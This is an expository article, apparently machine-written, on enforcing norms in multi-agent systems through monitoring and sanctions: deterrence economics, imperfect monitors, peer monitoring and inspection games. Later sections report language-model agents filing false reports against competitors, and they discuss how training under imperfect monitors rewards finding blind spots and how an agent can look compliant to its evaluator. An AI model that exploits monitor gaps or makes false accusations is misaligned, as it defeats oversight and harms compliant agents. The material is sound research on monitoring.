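# Enforcing norms by monitoring and sanctions when agents can hide their violations

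## How monitoring and sanctions are meant to enforce norms

A multi-agent system is a collection of computer programs, or agents, that share an environment and choose their own actions. The agents often work for different owners. In an online marketplace, for example, one agent may buy engine parts for an airline while another sells them for a manufacturer, and each tries to get the better price. Designers give such a marketplace norms to keep it orderly. A norm is a rule that requires or forbids certain behaviour but that agents are able to break, and breaking it is a violation. A multi-agent system with explicit norms and some means of enforcing them is called a normative multi-agent system.

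The usual way to enforce norms is to watch the agents and penalise those that break the rules. The monitor is the program, other agent or person that watches and decides whether a violation took place. The sanction is the penalty that follows a detected violation.

### From rule to penalty

In *Monitoring Compliance with E-Contracts and Norms*, Modgil, Oren and colleagues describe a purchase in which a supplier notifies a buyer that some goods are in stock. The buyer then has seven days either to cancel the order or to accept it and pay, unless the supplier goes bankrupt. The norm comes into force only when the notice arrives, so the buyer cannot violate it before then.

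Next, the monitor has to find out whether the buyer paid. If it accepts a message from the buyer as proof of payment, the buyer can send the message and keep the money. If it waits for the supplier to confirm that the money arrived, the supplier can stay silent and let the buyer receive an undeserved penalty. Modgil and colleagues therefore require the parties to agree in advance on which observable fact counts as payment, such as money in the supplier's account, and on a trusted observer who will report that fact to the monitor.

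Somebody also has to decide how often to check for violations. In *Norm enforceability in Electronic Institutions*, Criado, Argente and colleagues say that a system can check all the time, at fixed intervals, at random, or only after another agent complains. A check on only some actions, often chosen at random, is called an audit. How much an audit can reveal depends on the norm. One check of the bank account after the deadline shows whether the buyer paid. But a driver who is required to keep to the left can break the rule and return to compliance between two checks.

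If the seven days pass with neither a payment nor a cancellation, the monitor records a violation. In the example, the purchaser consists of a buying agent and a finance department, and the monitor also needs to establish which of them failed and whether anything excuses the failure.

*An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) divides enforcement among five roles. A detector notices behaviour that a norm covers, an evaluator decides whether it is a violation and which sanction fits, and an executor applies that sanction. Afterwards, a fourth role assesses whether past sanctions worked, and a fifth revises the rules. In the paper's sample program, an agent named alice has three seconds to reach a goal. If she misses the deadline and is not in an emergency, the program issues a fine, and a second norm gives an agent named bob two seconds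 to apply it. If bob fails, he faces removal from the system.

Monitoring and sanctions are meant to work mostly by deterring violations, so agents have to know about them beforehand. For that reason, Modgil and colleagues also want the monitoring system to notify agents when a norm comes into force and what the sanction for violating it will be.

### Why designers leave violations possible

Instead of monitoring and punishing violations, a designer can make them impossible, which the multi-agent literature calls regimentation. Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues (2013), in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, illustrate the difference with rail travel. On some trains, anyone can board without a ticket, but an inspector may come through and fine those who did. In a metro station with ticket barriers, a passenger without a ticket normally can't reach the platform, though they note that a determined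 passenger can break the barrier. Software barriers can be stricter. In some electronic marketplaces, a program called a governor sits between each agent and the market and lets through only the actions that the rules permit.

Where prevention works it is hard to beat, since nobody has to detect anything. Designers often choose sanctions anyway, and they have several reasons.

One reason to use sanctions instead of blocking every violation is to preserve agents' autonomy. Agents in an open marketplace come from outside, and the operator cannot rewrite how they decide. A system that blocks every violation also has to restrict who may join, because only agents built to its specification will function inside it. With sanctions, the operator can admit outside agents and let them make their own decisions.

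A designer can block a forbidden action but, as Andrighetto and colleagues point out, cannot in general force an autonomous agent to perform a required one. For example, filtering messages cannot make a buyer pay. The designer can attach consequences to not paying, but that is a sanction.

Sometimes breaking a rule is the right thing to do, and a hard-coded barrier cannot allow for a case its designer did not imagine. In *Runtime Revision of Sanctions in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz observe that designers struggle to write norms that suit every situation the agents will meet, and they propose adjusting the sanctions while the system runs.

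Finally, some rules concern the state of the world, which software does not control. According to *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026), a designer can make it impossible to execute a forbidden command but cannot guarantee that physical conditions stay within bounds. For example, a building's control system can block a command to switch off the heating in January, but a room may still get cold.

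Many systems combine prevention and sanctions. Their designers prevent violations of the rules that protect the system itself, such as who may log in and with what rights, and rely on sanctions to enforce the rest.

### Fines, reputation and exclusion

Sanctions come in three main kinds. A fine takes money, or whatever the agents treat as money. A loss of reputation makes other agents less willing to deal with the offender. Exclusion removes the offender from the system, temporarily or permanently. Either a central authority or the other agents can impose these sanctions, and *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes classic systems of both types. In some, specialised "guardian" agents issue fines and expulsions, while in others any agent that detects a violation punishes it directly.

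Fines, reputational sanctions and exclusion fail in different circumstances. A fine fails if the agent has no account to draw on. Reputational sanctions fail if others can't remember who broke the norm. Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith, in *Monitoring norms*, report from the social sciences that stigma and retaliation work best in small groups whose members meet repeatedly and know one another's identity. A trading program that can register again under a new name has little reputation to lose. How severe exclusion is depends on how much the agent could still have earned. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) used removal as the sanction in simulated competitions among language-model agents, with all later rewards set to zero. Their main runs lasted fifteen rounds, so an agent removed after the third round lost twelve rounds of possible reward, while an agent removed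 after the fourteenth lost one.

A designer needs a common scale to compare such different penalties with each other or with the profit from a violation. Economists measure each penalty by the amount of money the offender would find equally unpleasant to lose.

### The deterrence condition

The standard account of why sanctions work comes from the economist Gary Becker. In *The Economic Way of Looking at Life*, Becker (1992) traces the idea to a day in the 1960s when he was driving to Columbia University to examine a student. He was running late and had to choose between a paid car park and an illegal space on the street. He weighed the chance of a ticket and the size of the fine against the price of the car park, and parked on the street. He then reasoned that the city had presumably made a similar calculation when it decided how often to inspect parked cars and how large to make the fine.

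Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, turned this into a general model. A person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and effort would bring elsewhere. The version that matters for normative multi-agent systems is short. Let g be what the agent gains by violating the norm instead of complying, p the probability that it ends up sanctioned, and s the size of the sanction. With probability p a violation leaves the agent with g − s, and with probability 1 − p it leaves the agent with g. The average is

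p × (g − s) + (1 − p) × g = g − p × s.

Compliance brings zero on this scale. So a self-interested agent complies when

p × s > g,

which is the deterrence condition. The left-hand side is the expected penalty. If one violation in ten leads to a sanction (p = 0.1) and the sanction is 50, the expected penalty is 5. That deters an agent who would gain 4 by cheating. It does not deter an agent who would gain 6, and to stop that agent the designer must push the sanction above 60 or the probability above 0.12.

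Deterrence here depends only on the probability of detection multiplied by the sanction. Halving the probability from 0.1 to 0.05 and doubling the sanction from 50 to 100 leaves the expected penalty at 5. Checking costs money and raising the stated sanction costs almost nothing, so this method can look very cheap. *Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) gives the same argument in dollars. A $4,000 fine that reaches 25% of offenders deters as well as a $10,000 fine that reaches 10% of them, and the second policy needs far less enforcement. Taken to its limit, this reasoning favors the largest possible sanction and very rare checks.

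Even in theory, the sanction s is limited by what an agent can pay. If the buyer in the marketplace holds a balance of 20, s cannot exceed 20, and deterring a gain of 6 takes a probability p above 0.3. The one-for-one trade between p and s also assumes a risk-neutral agent, one that treats a one-in-ten chance of losing 50 as equivalent to losing 5 for certain. Becker showed that someone who enjoys risk responds more to a higher probability than to a proportionally higher punishment, and someone who dislikes risk responds less. In the statistics he cited for seven serious crimes in the United States, probability mostly had the stronger influence. He also suggested that courts may become reluctant to convict when the punishment is very harsh, in which case raising s lowers p.

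Becker asked how many offences a society should tolerate, given the cost of enforcement. A designer who wants every agent to comply faces a stricter requirement, because the expected sanction, p × s, must exceed what the most tempted agent would gain from a violation.

### What the condition takes for granted

An agent is sanctioned only if somebody checks the action, recognises it as a violation and then carries out the penalty. If each of these steps happens half the time, p is only 0.125. The condition also rests on five assumptions, and if one fails, no choice of p and s can make up for it. Each of the eight cases below breaks at least one of these assumptions.

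The monitor must be able to recognise a violation. Criado and colleagues met this problem while building mWater, an electronic market for water rights modelled on Spanish regulations. The national rules require the parties to register every transfer within fifteen days, but the local procedure leaves it to them to start the registration. If two farmers agree on a sale and never register it, nothing in the system blocks the seller's right, so the seller can keep drawing water that has already been sold. The institution learns of this only when somebody complains. Other monitors, called imperfect monitors, observe the relevant behaviour but cannot always tell compliance from violation, as with a speed camera that covers only part of the road.

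The probability p must not depend on what the agent does. This was roughly true for Becker's parked car, since the inspectors' rounds set the odds and he could do little to change them. A software agent may be able to change its odds a lot through concealment, which is anything an agent does to make its violation less likely to be detected or proved. Concealment lowers the catch rate, the probability that a violating agent is detected. Once an agent can spend resources to lower its catch rate, for instance by hiding evidence from an auditor, p is partly the agent's choice and the designer can no longer treat it as fixed.

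Monitoring must avoid accusing compliant agents as well as catch violators, because false accusations are unfair and weaken deterrence. Suppose a compliant agent is sanctioned with probability q. Compliance then carries an expected penalty of q × s, and the condition for deterrence becomes (p − q) × s > g. With p = 0.1, q = 0.04 and s = 50, the left-hand side falls from 5 to 3, so an agent who would gain 4 by cheating now cheats. False reports aimed at competitors are worse than random errors, and Ye and Steinhardt observed them in simulations. In their simplest design, any report by one agent led to the immediate removal of another. Half the agents were models that the researchers had trained on bad advice or insecure code, neither related to the simulations. In a simulated social media market and a competition between chatbots, these models filed false reports against competitors, and the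 mechanism removed well-behaved agents nearly as fast as badly behaved ones. In a third setting, a shared fishery, the same models mostly reported accurately, probably because removing a real overfisher was in their own interest.

Someone must be able to carry out the sanction and must do so. In the program by Yan and colleagues, bob fines alice because he faces removal if he does not. Neither of the program's two norms obliges anyone to remove bob. A designer can add a norm for that, and another to enforce that one, but the chain has to end with something that acts without the threat of a sanction, usually the platform.

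The last assumption is that the agent acts on expected penalties. This is only partly true of people. Becker accepted that many would not commit a profitable crime even with no danger of detection, and Andrighetto and colleagues warn that introducing a fine may increase violations because it destroys a moral reason to comply. The assumption was safer for classic software agents, since the experimenter could program them to weigh gains against penalties. It is less safe for language models. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) points out that the field's definition of a normative system presupposes agents with a designed cognitive mechanism, whereas a language model's mechanisms may be unknown even to the researcher who studies it. Such a model might respond to penalties much as Becker's driver did, or erratically. It might also be a sanction-insensitive agent, meaning that its choices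 do not change when the expected penalty changes, in which case no value of s is large enough to deter it.

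## A speed camera that cannot see the whole violation

In this example, sanctions work as intended and only the monitor is weak. A road has a speed limit of 60 mph, but its camera can detect only whether a car is going faster than 70. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2014), in *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors*, use this example to work out which norm such a camera can enforce. Their method never flags a driver who kept to 60, but it misses some drivers who were speeding.

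### What the camera can tell apart

A conditional norm in this framework has four parts: a condition that brings it into force, something the agent must or must not do, a deadline, and a sanction. An agent violates an obligation if it has not done what the norm requires by the deadline. It violates a prohibition if it does the forbidden thing before the deadline, when the ban ends.

The road has three positions. A car passes position 1, then position 2, where it travels at 60, 70 or 80 mph, and then position 3. The designer can write the speed limit as a prohibition:

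(p1, P(p2 ∧ (s70 ∨ s80)), p3).

Here p1, p2 and p3 stand for the car's position, s70 and s80 for its speed, and P for "prohibited". Once the car has passed position 1, it must not be at position 2 at a speed of 70 or 80 before it reaches position 3. The formula leaves out the sanction, which plays no part in detection. The designer can also write the limit as an obligation to be at position 2 at a speed of 60 before reaching position 3. The same trips violate both versions, but a speeding car breaks the prohibition at position 2 and the obligation only at position 3, when the deadline arrives.

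Alechina and colleagues define a monitor by the yes/no tests it can run on the current state. This camera can test whether the car is at position 1, whether it is at position 2, whether it is at position 3, and whether its speed is either 60 or 70. Two states are indistinguishable if every test gives the same result in both. For a car at position 2, the results are no, yes, no, yes at both 60 and 70, but at 80 the last result is no. Two paths, meaning sequences of states, are indistinguishable if their states are indistinguishable at every step. The camera therefore cannot tell a trip at 60 from a trip at 70, but it can tell both from a trip at 80.

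The monitor considers every path that would have produced the same answers. If all of them violate the norm, the verdict is "violated", and if none do, it is "obeyed". If only some do, the verdict is "undefined".

| Speed at position 2 | What the driver did under the 60 mph limit | Verdict on a 60 mph limit | Verdict on a 70 mph limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | complied | undefined | obeyed |
| 70 | violated | undefined | obeyed |
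| 80 | violated | violated | violated |

This camera never returns "obeyed" for the 60 mph limit, so even a driver who goes at exactly 60 cannot use its record to prove compliance. A monitor is perfect for a norm if it never returns "undefined", so this camera is perfect for a limit of 70 but not for a limit of 60.

### The best norm the camera can enforce

When a better camera is too expensive or impossible, Alechina and colleagues change the norm instead. The replacement may depend only on what the camera can detect, and every violation of the replacement must also be a violation of the original. The second requirement rules out false accusations, but it means the camera misses some violations of the original.

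At position 2, the camera sorts cars into two groups, those going 60 or 70 and those going 80. To weaken a prohibition, the designer keeps just the groups that contain only forbidden behaviour. The original norm forbids 70 and 80 but permits 60, so the designer drops the first group, and the new norm forbids only 80. Keeping both groups would catch every speeder but also fine drivers going 60.

For an obligation, the designer does the opposite and accepts every group that overlaps with the required behaviour. The original norm requires 60, so the new one accepts the group for 60 or 70. (The paper prints the symbol for the other group here, which contradicts its own definition.) Both versions of the norm become a speed limit of 70.

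Conditions and deadlines may need similar changes, although this camera observes both directly. Write a minus sign for the largest set of cases that the monitor can be sure about, and a plus sign for the smallest set it can recognise that leaves no case out. With c for the condition, φ for the behaviour and d for the deadline, the replacements are

(c⁻, P(φ⁻), d⁺) for a prohibition and (c⁻, O(φ⁺), d⁻) for an obligation.

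Every change favours the agent. The norm takes effect only when the monitor can establish that it should, a ban ends as soon as it might have ended, and an obligation falls due only when the deadline has certainly passed.

Alechina and colleagues prove that these replacements are optimal, meaning that no other norm that meets the two requirements detects a violation the replacement misses. The proof covers every system consistent with the known facts of the domain, such as that a car has one speed at a time. This excludes norms that work by coincidence. Suppose the camera could also record colour, and every car now driving at 70 happened to be red. A ban on red cars would catch them all, but it would also catch any red car that later drove at 60.

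The designer gives up every violation at 70. The size of that loss depends on how many drivers go at 70, but the definition of optimality doesn't account for this because it compares sets of possible trips rather than numbers of drivers.

### Drivers who know the camera

The formalism also leaves out how drivers choose their speed. Alechina and colleagues do say that agents need to know which norms are actually in force so that they can decide rationally whether to comply. A rational driver who knows which norms are in force and gains by arriving sooner goes at 70. The probability of a sanction at that speed is zero, so no fine is large enough to satisfy the deterrence condition.

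Imagine 100 drivers on a road with a limit of 60 who know nothing about the camera's limitations. Sixty of them drive at 60, twenty at 70 and twenty at 80, and the camera catches only the twenty at 80, which is half of the violations. Then they all learn how it works. The fastest twenty slow down to 70, and thirty of those who had kept to 60 for fear of a fine speed up to 70. Now seventy drivers break the limit and the camera catches none of them. The camera still does some good, because nobody drives at 80 any more. But the norm it can enforce has replaced the one the designer wanted, and the records show perfect compliance with the new norm.

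British police deliberately leave a similar gap in speed camera enforcement. Of the 33 forces that answered an *Auto Express* survey, 23 said their cameras activate only when a driver exceeds the limit by 10% plus 2 mph, according to The Week's *Speed camera tolerances*. On a 70 mph motorway, the threshold is 79 mph, which anyone who reads the article can work out.

Other researchers keep the norm unchanged and try to improve the monitoring. None of the studies below included an agent that searches for the monitor's blind spot, so their results show how well each method works against agents that don't.

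### Reconstructing what the monitor missed

Changing the norm is sometimes impossible. Criado and Such (2015), in *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*, point out that an online marketplace such as eBay cannot rewrite trading law to suit its monitors. They propose that the monitor infer the actions it missed from the ones it observed.

In one example, three robots move between six offices, and a norm forbids a robot from entering an office that another robot occupies. Cameras cover some of the corridors. Robots 1, 2 and 3 start in offices A, D and E. At the same time, robot 1 moves from A to B on camera, and the other two enter A through corridors without cameras. Robots 2 and 3 have broken the norm because robot 1 was in A when they set off. A monitor that relies only on its cameras detects neither violation.

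At the next step, a camera records robot 3 leaving A. Robot 3 can only have come from E, so the monitor can identify its violation. Robot 2 never appears on camera, but the corridors out of D lead only to A and E, which are both occupied, so robot 2 broke the norm whichever way it went.

Criado and Such simulated this kind of building with up to 500 offices and 250 robots. With cameras on 40% of the corridors, an ordinary monitor detected 31% of the violations. Their method identified 40%, and in a further 12% it established that a robot had broken the norm but not which forbidden move the robot had made. A more exhaustive search for explanations is possible, but the computation it requires grows exponentially, and the quicker method did about as well in the small buildings where they could test both.

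The simulated robots chose their moves at random, and a robot that wanted to avoid detection could do better. Robot 3 revealed its violation by passing a camera afterward. If it had instead returned from A to E by the unwatched corridor, the monitor could not have reached a verdict, because the robot could have lawfully gone from E to F, which was empty. The monitor reports only what it can prove, so an evasive agent needs to leave one lawful explanation possible. Reconstruction makes this harder because the agent has to consider later cameras as well as nearby ones. Robot 2 had no lawful move that could have provided such an explanation.

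### Spending more, and spending it better

A system's operator can also pay for stricter monitoring. Fagundes, Ossowski and Meneguzzi, in *Analyzing the tradeoff between efficiency and cost of norm enforcement*, simulated agents travelling along one-way lanes. The authority detects an agent going the wrong way with a fixed probability, fines it and turns it around. Raising that probability costs more, while income from fines depends on agents committing violations. With ten agents, this income covered the cost of enforcement up to a detection probability of about 0.09, and the surplus was largest at 0.03. The researchers warn that such a low probability might leave so many agents going the wrong way that the norms no longer coordinate the traffic.

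These agents know the detection probability and act selfishly on it, much as Becker's driver did. They can't look for a blind spot, however, because the researchers set the same probability for every norm and every place. The speed camera, in contrast, detects a driver at 80 with probability 1 and a driver at 70 with probability 0. A hundred more cameras of the same kind would still miss the driver at 70, so spending more helps there only if it buys a camera that can tell 60 from 70.

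An enforcer with a fixed budget must choose which monitors to buy. In *Bounded-Monitor Placement in Normative Environments*, Krzisch, Oren and Meneguzzi give each norm a number for the harm a violation does to society, and each monitor a price. Trying every combination of monitors soon takes too long, so they tested simple rules that cover one norm at a time. The more accurate rule picks the norm with the most harm per unit of extra monitoring cost.

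Suppose the budget is 10. One monitor costs 10 and covers a norm whose violation does 20 units of harm. Another costs 5 and covers two norms whose violations do 12 and 10 units. A simple rule that starts with the most harmful norm spends the whole budget on the first monitor and protects against 20 units of harm. The better rule starts with the 12-unit norm, and because the same monitor also covers the 10-unit norm, it protects against 22. In the experiments, the better rule was more accurate than the simpler one in almost all of the eight test domains, and it handled nearly 300 norms in under a second.

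Krzisch and colleagues assume that the penalty is large enough to stop any violation the monitors can detect. If so, their method works fairly well against an agent that knows where the monitors are. Such an agent would break every uncovered norm, and the method tries to minimise the resulting harm. But it counts the harm from each norm only once, even though an agent that cannot profitably break the covered norms may break an uncovered one repeatedly.

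A cheap monitor may also be unable to detect any violation on its own. *Resource-Bounded Norm Monitoring in Multi-agent Systems* (Criado, 2018) describes a smart home whose residents must not turn the thermostat up or down, and must not open the window while the air conditioner is on. A window sensor costs 1, an air-conditioner sensor costs 5, and the owner has 5 to spend. The window sensor alone cannot establish a violation because it does not detect whether the air conditioner is running. Criado's method selects the air-conditioner sensor, which covers both thermostat norms but leaves the window unmonitored.

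In small random simulations, this method detected 89% of the violations and instances of compliance that the best possible choice of sensors would have detected. As with the robots, the agents in these simulations acted at random. In separate tests, Criado used agents that planned their actions to reach a goal, but the goal did not include avoiding the sensors, as a resident who knows which sensor the owner bought could do by opening the window.

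### Keeping the odds secret

An agent must know or guess where a blind spot is to exploit it, so the operator might try to keep agents ignorant. Meneguzzi, Logan and Fagundes (2014), in *Norm Monitoring with Asymmetric Information*, study what happens when agents misjudge how likely detection is. Their agents cross a grid of 25 cells, one of which is a no-parking zone. An agent that stops there gains 0.5 if undetected and loses 1 if detected.

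Eleven agents each learned the best behaviour for a different detection probability, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. All eleven then entered a world where the probability was 0.5. Agents that had learned under weaker enforcement incurred more sanctions than they expected, so they could tell that something was wrong. Agents that had learned under stricter enforcement received the reward they expected and had no reason to change. An operator could therefore monitor newcomers closely until their habits settle, then monitor less and keep most of the compliance.

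The payoffs show how far the operator would have to cut before deception mattered. If p is the probability of detection, an illegal stop earns on average

0.5 × (1 − p) − p = 0.5 − 1.5p,

which is positive only when p is below one third. At 0.5, even a fully informed agent would have no reason to stop in the zone. The secret starts to save money if the operator lowers the true probability to, say, 0.2 while the agents still believe that it is 0.5. They keep away from the zone, although stopping there would now earn 0.2 on average.

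This works only on agents that have stopped experimenting. An agent that breaks the rule now and then will discover the lower probability, and at 0.2 it profits on average from these violations. Agents that share their experiences would need fewer trials each. The fish vendors in Chile discussed later also learned to anticipate inspections. The camera's limits are even easier to discover, because a driver who makes ten trips at 70 without a fine has a good idea of what it can detect.

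For an AI model, that search can happen during training. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) argues that training a model with an imperfect monitor present favours behaviour that finds the monitor's gaps. The paper also considers systems in which agents monitor one another. If each agent complies only where somebody would notice a violation, overall compliance depends on the place where violations are hardest to notice. The paper predicts, from argument rather than experiment, that agents will develop shared habits around such gaps. The drivers who all settle at 70 would be a simple case.

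### An agent more discerning than its monitor

The driver can tell 60 from 70, a difference the camera cannot detect. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, October 2026) presents a theorem that covers such mismatches in general. The paper describes an agent and its evaluator by which situations each can tell apart. The work is about testing what AI systems can do, but the reasoning also applies to norms.

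Suppose the agent draws every distinction the evaluator draws, and perhaps more. It can then work out how any situation looks to the evaluator and answer as if it noticed nothing else. Mahran proves that such an agent can pass every test the evaluator can grade, provided each item has an acceptable answer. If a compliant agent's behaviour depends only on what the evaluator can perceive, the more discerning agent can be indistinguishable from it. Harder tests do not solve this, because they do not change what the evaluator can tell apart.

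The result is less bleak for norm enforcement than it may sound, because an agent that behaves exactly like a compliant one in every situation is compliant, whatever else it could have done. The danger comes from actions that the evaluator cannot tell apart. Mahran shows that an agent can choose freely among outputs that look the same to the evaluator, just as a driver can choose between 60 and 70 if the camera cannot distinguish the two speeds.

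The remedies are a sharper evaluator or another source of information that the agent cannot influence. An extra monitor helps only if it distinguishes cases that the existing ones cannot tell apart. A second camera of the same model would not help, but clocks at positions 1 and 3 would, because a car that holds 70 all the way arrives sooner than one that holds 60. However, a driver could still pass position 2 at 70 and slow down afterwards.

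The theorem rests on strong assumptions. An agent's response must depend only on what it perceives at that moment, so the result does not cover agents that remember earlier tests. Each party must either separate two situations or confuse them completely, whereas real perception is noisy and comes in degrees. The agent must also know how the evaluator perceives. If it guesses wrong, its behaviour will differ from that of the agent it imitates, though Mahran points out that this alone does not reveal an intention to conceal anything. The theorem also shows only that a suitable way of behaving exists. A particular agent might be unable to compute it or might not be inclined to use it.

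## Agents paid to monitor one another

Because checking takes effort, a self-interested agent will monitor others only if doing so is worth its while. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2016) presents a system that relies on such agents as monitors.

Their example is a website where agents post content. Norms forbid abusive comments and copyrighted images, and the operator risks a fine or a lawsuit if they appear. Checking every post may cost the operator too much. It could fine violators to pay for the checks, as in the one-way lanes that Fagundes and colleagues simulated, but here an agent can leave without paying and register again under a new name. So the agents check one another's posts to earn tokens, which they need in order to post. A system with this kind of internal currency is called a scrip system.

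### How the tokens move

An agent that wants to post gives up one token and asks for volunteers to check the post. The system picks one volunteer at random as the monitor. If the monitor finds a violation, the system discards the post and rewards the monitor. Otherwise, the post goes up and the monitor earns nothing.

A monitor who finds a violation receives 1/b tokens, where b is the fraction of posts that break the norm. If b = 0.2, one check in five earns 5 tokens, so the average check earns one token, which is the price of a post.

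The posting fee goes to a random agent, and another random agent with at least 1/b tokens pays the reward. This keeps the total number of tokens constant. If a central bank collected the fees and paid the rewards instead, the total would rise when monitors were lucky and fall when they weren't. Agents with plenty of tokens have no reason to volunteer to monitor, and agents with none cannot post. Each agent follows a threshold rule, volunteering only while it holds fewer than k tokens.

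An agent whose post fails the check loses the benefit of posting and does not get its token back, but it pays no fine. The design works partly by prevention, since a rejected post never appears.

*Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2018) explains why these monitors need no monitors of their own. A monitor has to produce evidence that others can verify with almost no effort, so a false accusation earns nothing, and a monitor that keeps quiet about a real violation gives up its reward. This removes the motive for the false reports that Ye and Steinhardt observed and avoids the chain of enforcers that began with alice and bob. The argument leaves out retaliation against agents that report, which comes up later in a simulated town.

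### Honest mistakes and deliberate violations

Suppose first that agents break the norm only by accident, and that a bad post is worth no more to them than a good one. Alechina and colleagues prove that the mechanism then has an equilibrium with perfect enforcement, in which monitors check every post and catch every violation. Equilibrium here means that no agent can gain more than a tiny amount by changing only its own behaviour. The proof requires many agents that care enough about future posts. Perfect enforcement can last because mistakes continue however good the monitoring is, so monitors always have something to find. In another equilibrium, nobody volunteers to monitor and every post goes up unchecked. The researchers suggest that the operator announce the better equilibrium and ask agents to follow it.

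The proof depends on a steady supply of volunteers, which in turn depends on how the tokens are spread among the agents. In simulations with an average of two tokens per agent, k = 5 and b = 0.2, a system of 1,000 agents stayed very close to the predicted distribution for a million rounds. With 100 agents, the largest deviation was about ten times bigger, which the researchers consider tolerable. Even when every agent started with no tokens or nine, the system settled within about five rounds per agent. It also settled when five agents paid one token each towards a reward, although more agents then ended up with none. These simulations test the currency rather than the enforcement, because the researchers programmed the agents to follow the threshold rule.

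If a bad post is worth κ > 1 to the agent while a good post is still worth 1, perfect enforcement becomes impossible. If monitors caught every violation, no agent would submit a bad post. Monitors would then never earn a reward, so they would stop checking, and agents would submit bad posts again.

Alechina and colleagues therefore have the operator choose a small tolerable violation rate, β\*, and set the reward at 1/β\* tokens. The operator sends only some posts to monitors, and chooses which ones after the agent has submitted. An unchecked bad post earns κ and a checked one earns nothing, so good and bad posts earn the same on average when the probability of a check is 1 − 1/κ, which is one half when κ = 2. If β\* is 1%, then 10,000 posts include about 100 bad ones. Monitors check 5,000 posts and catch 50 of the bad ones, while the other 50 are published. At 100 tokens per violation caught,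 the monitors again earn an average of one token per check.

Since both kinds of post pay equally well, the operator has to hold the violation rate at its target, β\*, of 1% by adjusting how often monitors check posts. It estimates the actual rate, β, from what monitors find, and sets the probability of a check at 1 − β\*/(βκ). If the rate doubles to 2%, monitors check 75% of posts and violations are no longer profitable. If it falls to 0.5%, checks stop and agents start breaking the norm again. The operator "perversely" wants a few violations so that monitors keep their income, so it can make β\* as small as it likes but not zero.

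Monitoring without fines is expensive. If a bad post is worth ten times as much to its poster as a good one, monitors have to check 90% of posts.

### The inspection game

Game theorists model the same conflict as the inspection game. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) describes the standard version, in which an agent decides whether to violate a norm and, at the same time, a monitor decides whether to check. Suppose a check costs the monitor 1 and catching a violation pays it 5. The agent gains 10 from a violation, and the sanction if it is caught is 40.

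No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the agent always complies, the monitor stops checking, and the agent then does better by violating. If the agent always violates, the monitor always checks, and the agent then does better by complying. In equilibrium, both therefore choose at random, each with probabilities that make the other indifferent between its two options.

If agents violate with probability x, a check earns the monitor 5x − 1 on average, which is zero at x = 1/5. If monitors check with probability y, a violation earns the agent 10 − 40y on average, which is zero at y = 1/4. The expected penalty then equals the gain, so the equilibrium is at the boundary of the deterrence condition.

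| Change to the game | Violation rate | Checking rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/5 | 1/4 |
| Sanction rises from 40 to 80 | 1/5 | 1/8 |
| Reward for a catch rises from 5 to 10 | 1/10 | 1/4 |

Doubling the sanction halves how often the monitor checks but doesn't change the violation rate. In Becker's model the city sets the probability of detection, but here it is chosen by the monitor, who can check less when agents have more to fear from being caught. Only the monitor's costs and rewards change the violation rate. A reward of 100 lowers it to 1%, but no finite reward lowers it to zero.

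Blockchain designers pay some participants to verify the work of others. Once cheating is rare enough, these verifiers rationally stop checking, a problem the designers call the verifier's dilemma. *It Takes Two* (2024) states that as the fraction of cheats tends to zero, no bounded reward for catching one covers the cost of checking. *opML* (2024) describes the same problem for validators of machine-learning computations.

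The claim that sanctions leave the violation rate unchanged holds for the equilibrium, but a designer shouldn't assume that agents will reach it. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, attribute the deterrent effect of punishment to limits on how far people reason about one another. Agents that learn by imitation can also depart from the equilibrium. Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors who copied more successful peers. Crime and inspection rose and fell in cycles until, by chance, either all citizens committed crimes or none did. Very large penalties usually eliminated crime, as did penalties barely above the gain from it, while intermediate penalties were the least likely to.

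### Committing to a checking rate

The result changes if the monitor can commit in advance. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses an inspector who announces a checking rate and leaves each decision to a verifiable random device, such as a roulette wheel. If the announced rate is 26%, a violation earns 10 − 0.26 × 40 = −0.4 on average, so a self-interested agent always complies. The inspector keeps checking despite never finding a violation, whereas a monitor free to choose would stop. Committed random audits, covered in the next section, rely on this commitment.

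Von Stengel's commitment result requires an inspector that prefers compliance to catching violators, but a monitor paid by rewards for catching violators has the opposite preference. If it committed to checking 26% of actions, it would pay for the checks and earn nothing. If it committed to 24%, every agent would violate, and the monitor would earn 0.24 × (5 − 1) = 0.96 per action. Andreozzi (2004), in *Rewarding policemen increases crime*, likewise found that when the inspector moves first, stronger incentives to enforce the law lead to more violations.

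The website's operator commits to a probability of sending each post to a monitor, but it cannot guarantee that the monitor will look at it. If κ = 2 and the operator sent slightly more than half the posts, deliberate violations would end and the monitors would lose their income. The operator might avoid this by planting its own bad posts, if monitors could not tell them from real ones.

### When the monitor looks and finds nothing

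So far we have assumed that a check always reveals a violation. Alechina and colleagues say that they can easily adapt the mechanism to monitors that sometimes miss one. This holds only up to a point, because the heaviest penalty for a violation is rejection of the post. Suppose κ = 2 and monitors recognise only 40% of bad posts. Even if they check every post, a bad one earns 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 on average, more than a good one, so no checking rate can deter the agent.

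Concealment also makes the operator underestimate the violation rate. Suppose 1% of posts are bad, as intended, but half of them are disguised well enough to get past the monitors. The operator then measures a rate of 0.5% and, following its formula, stops the checks.

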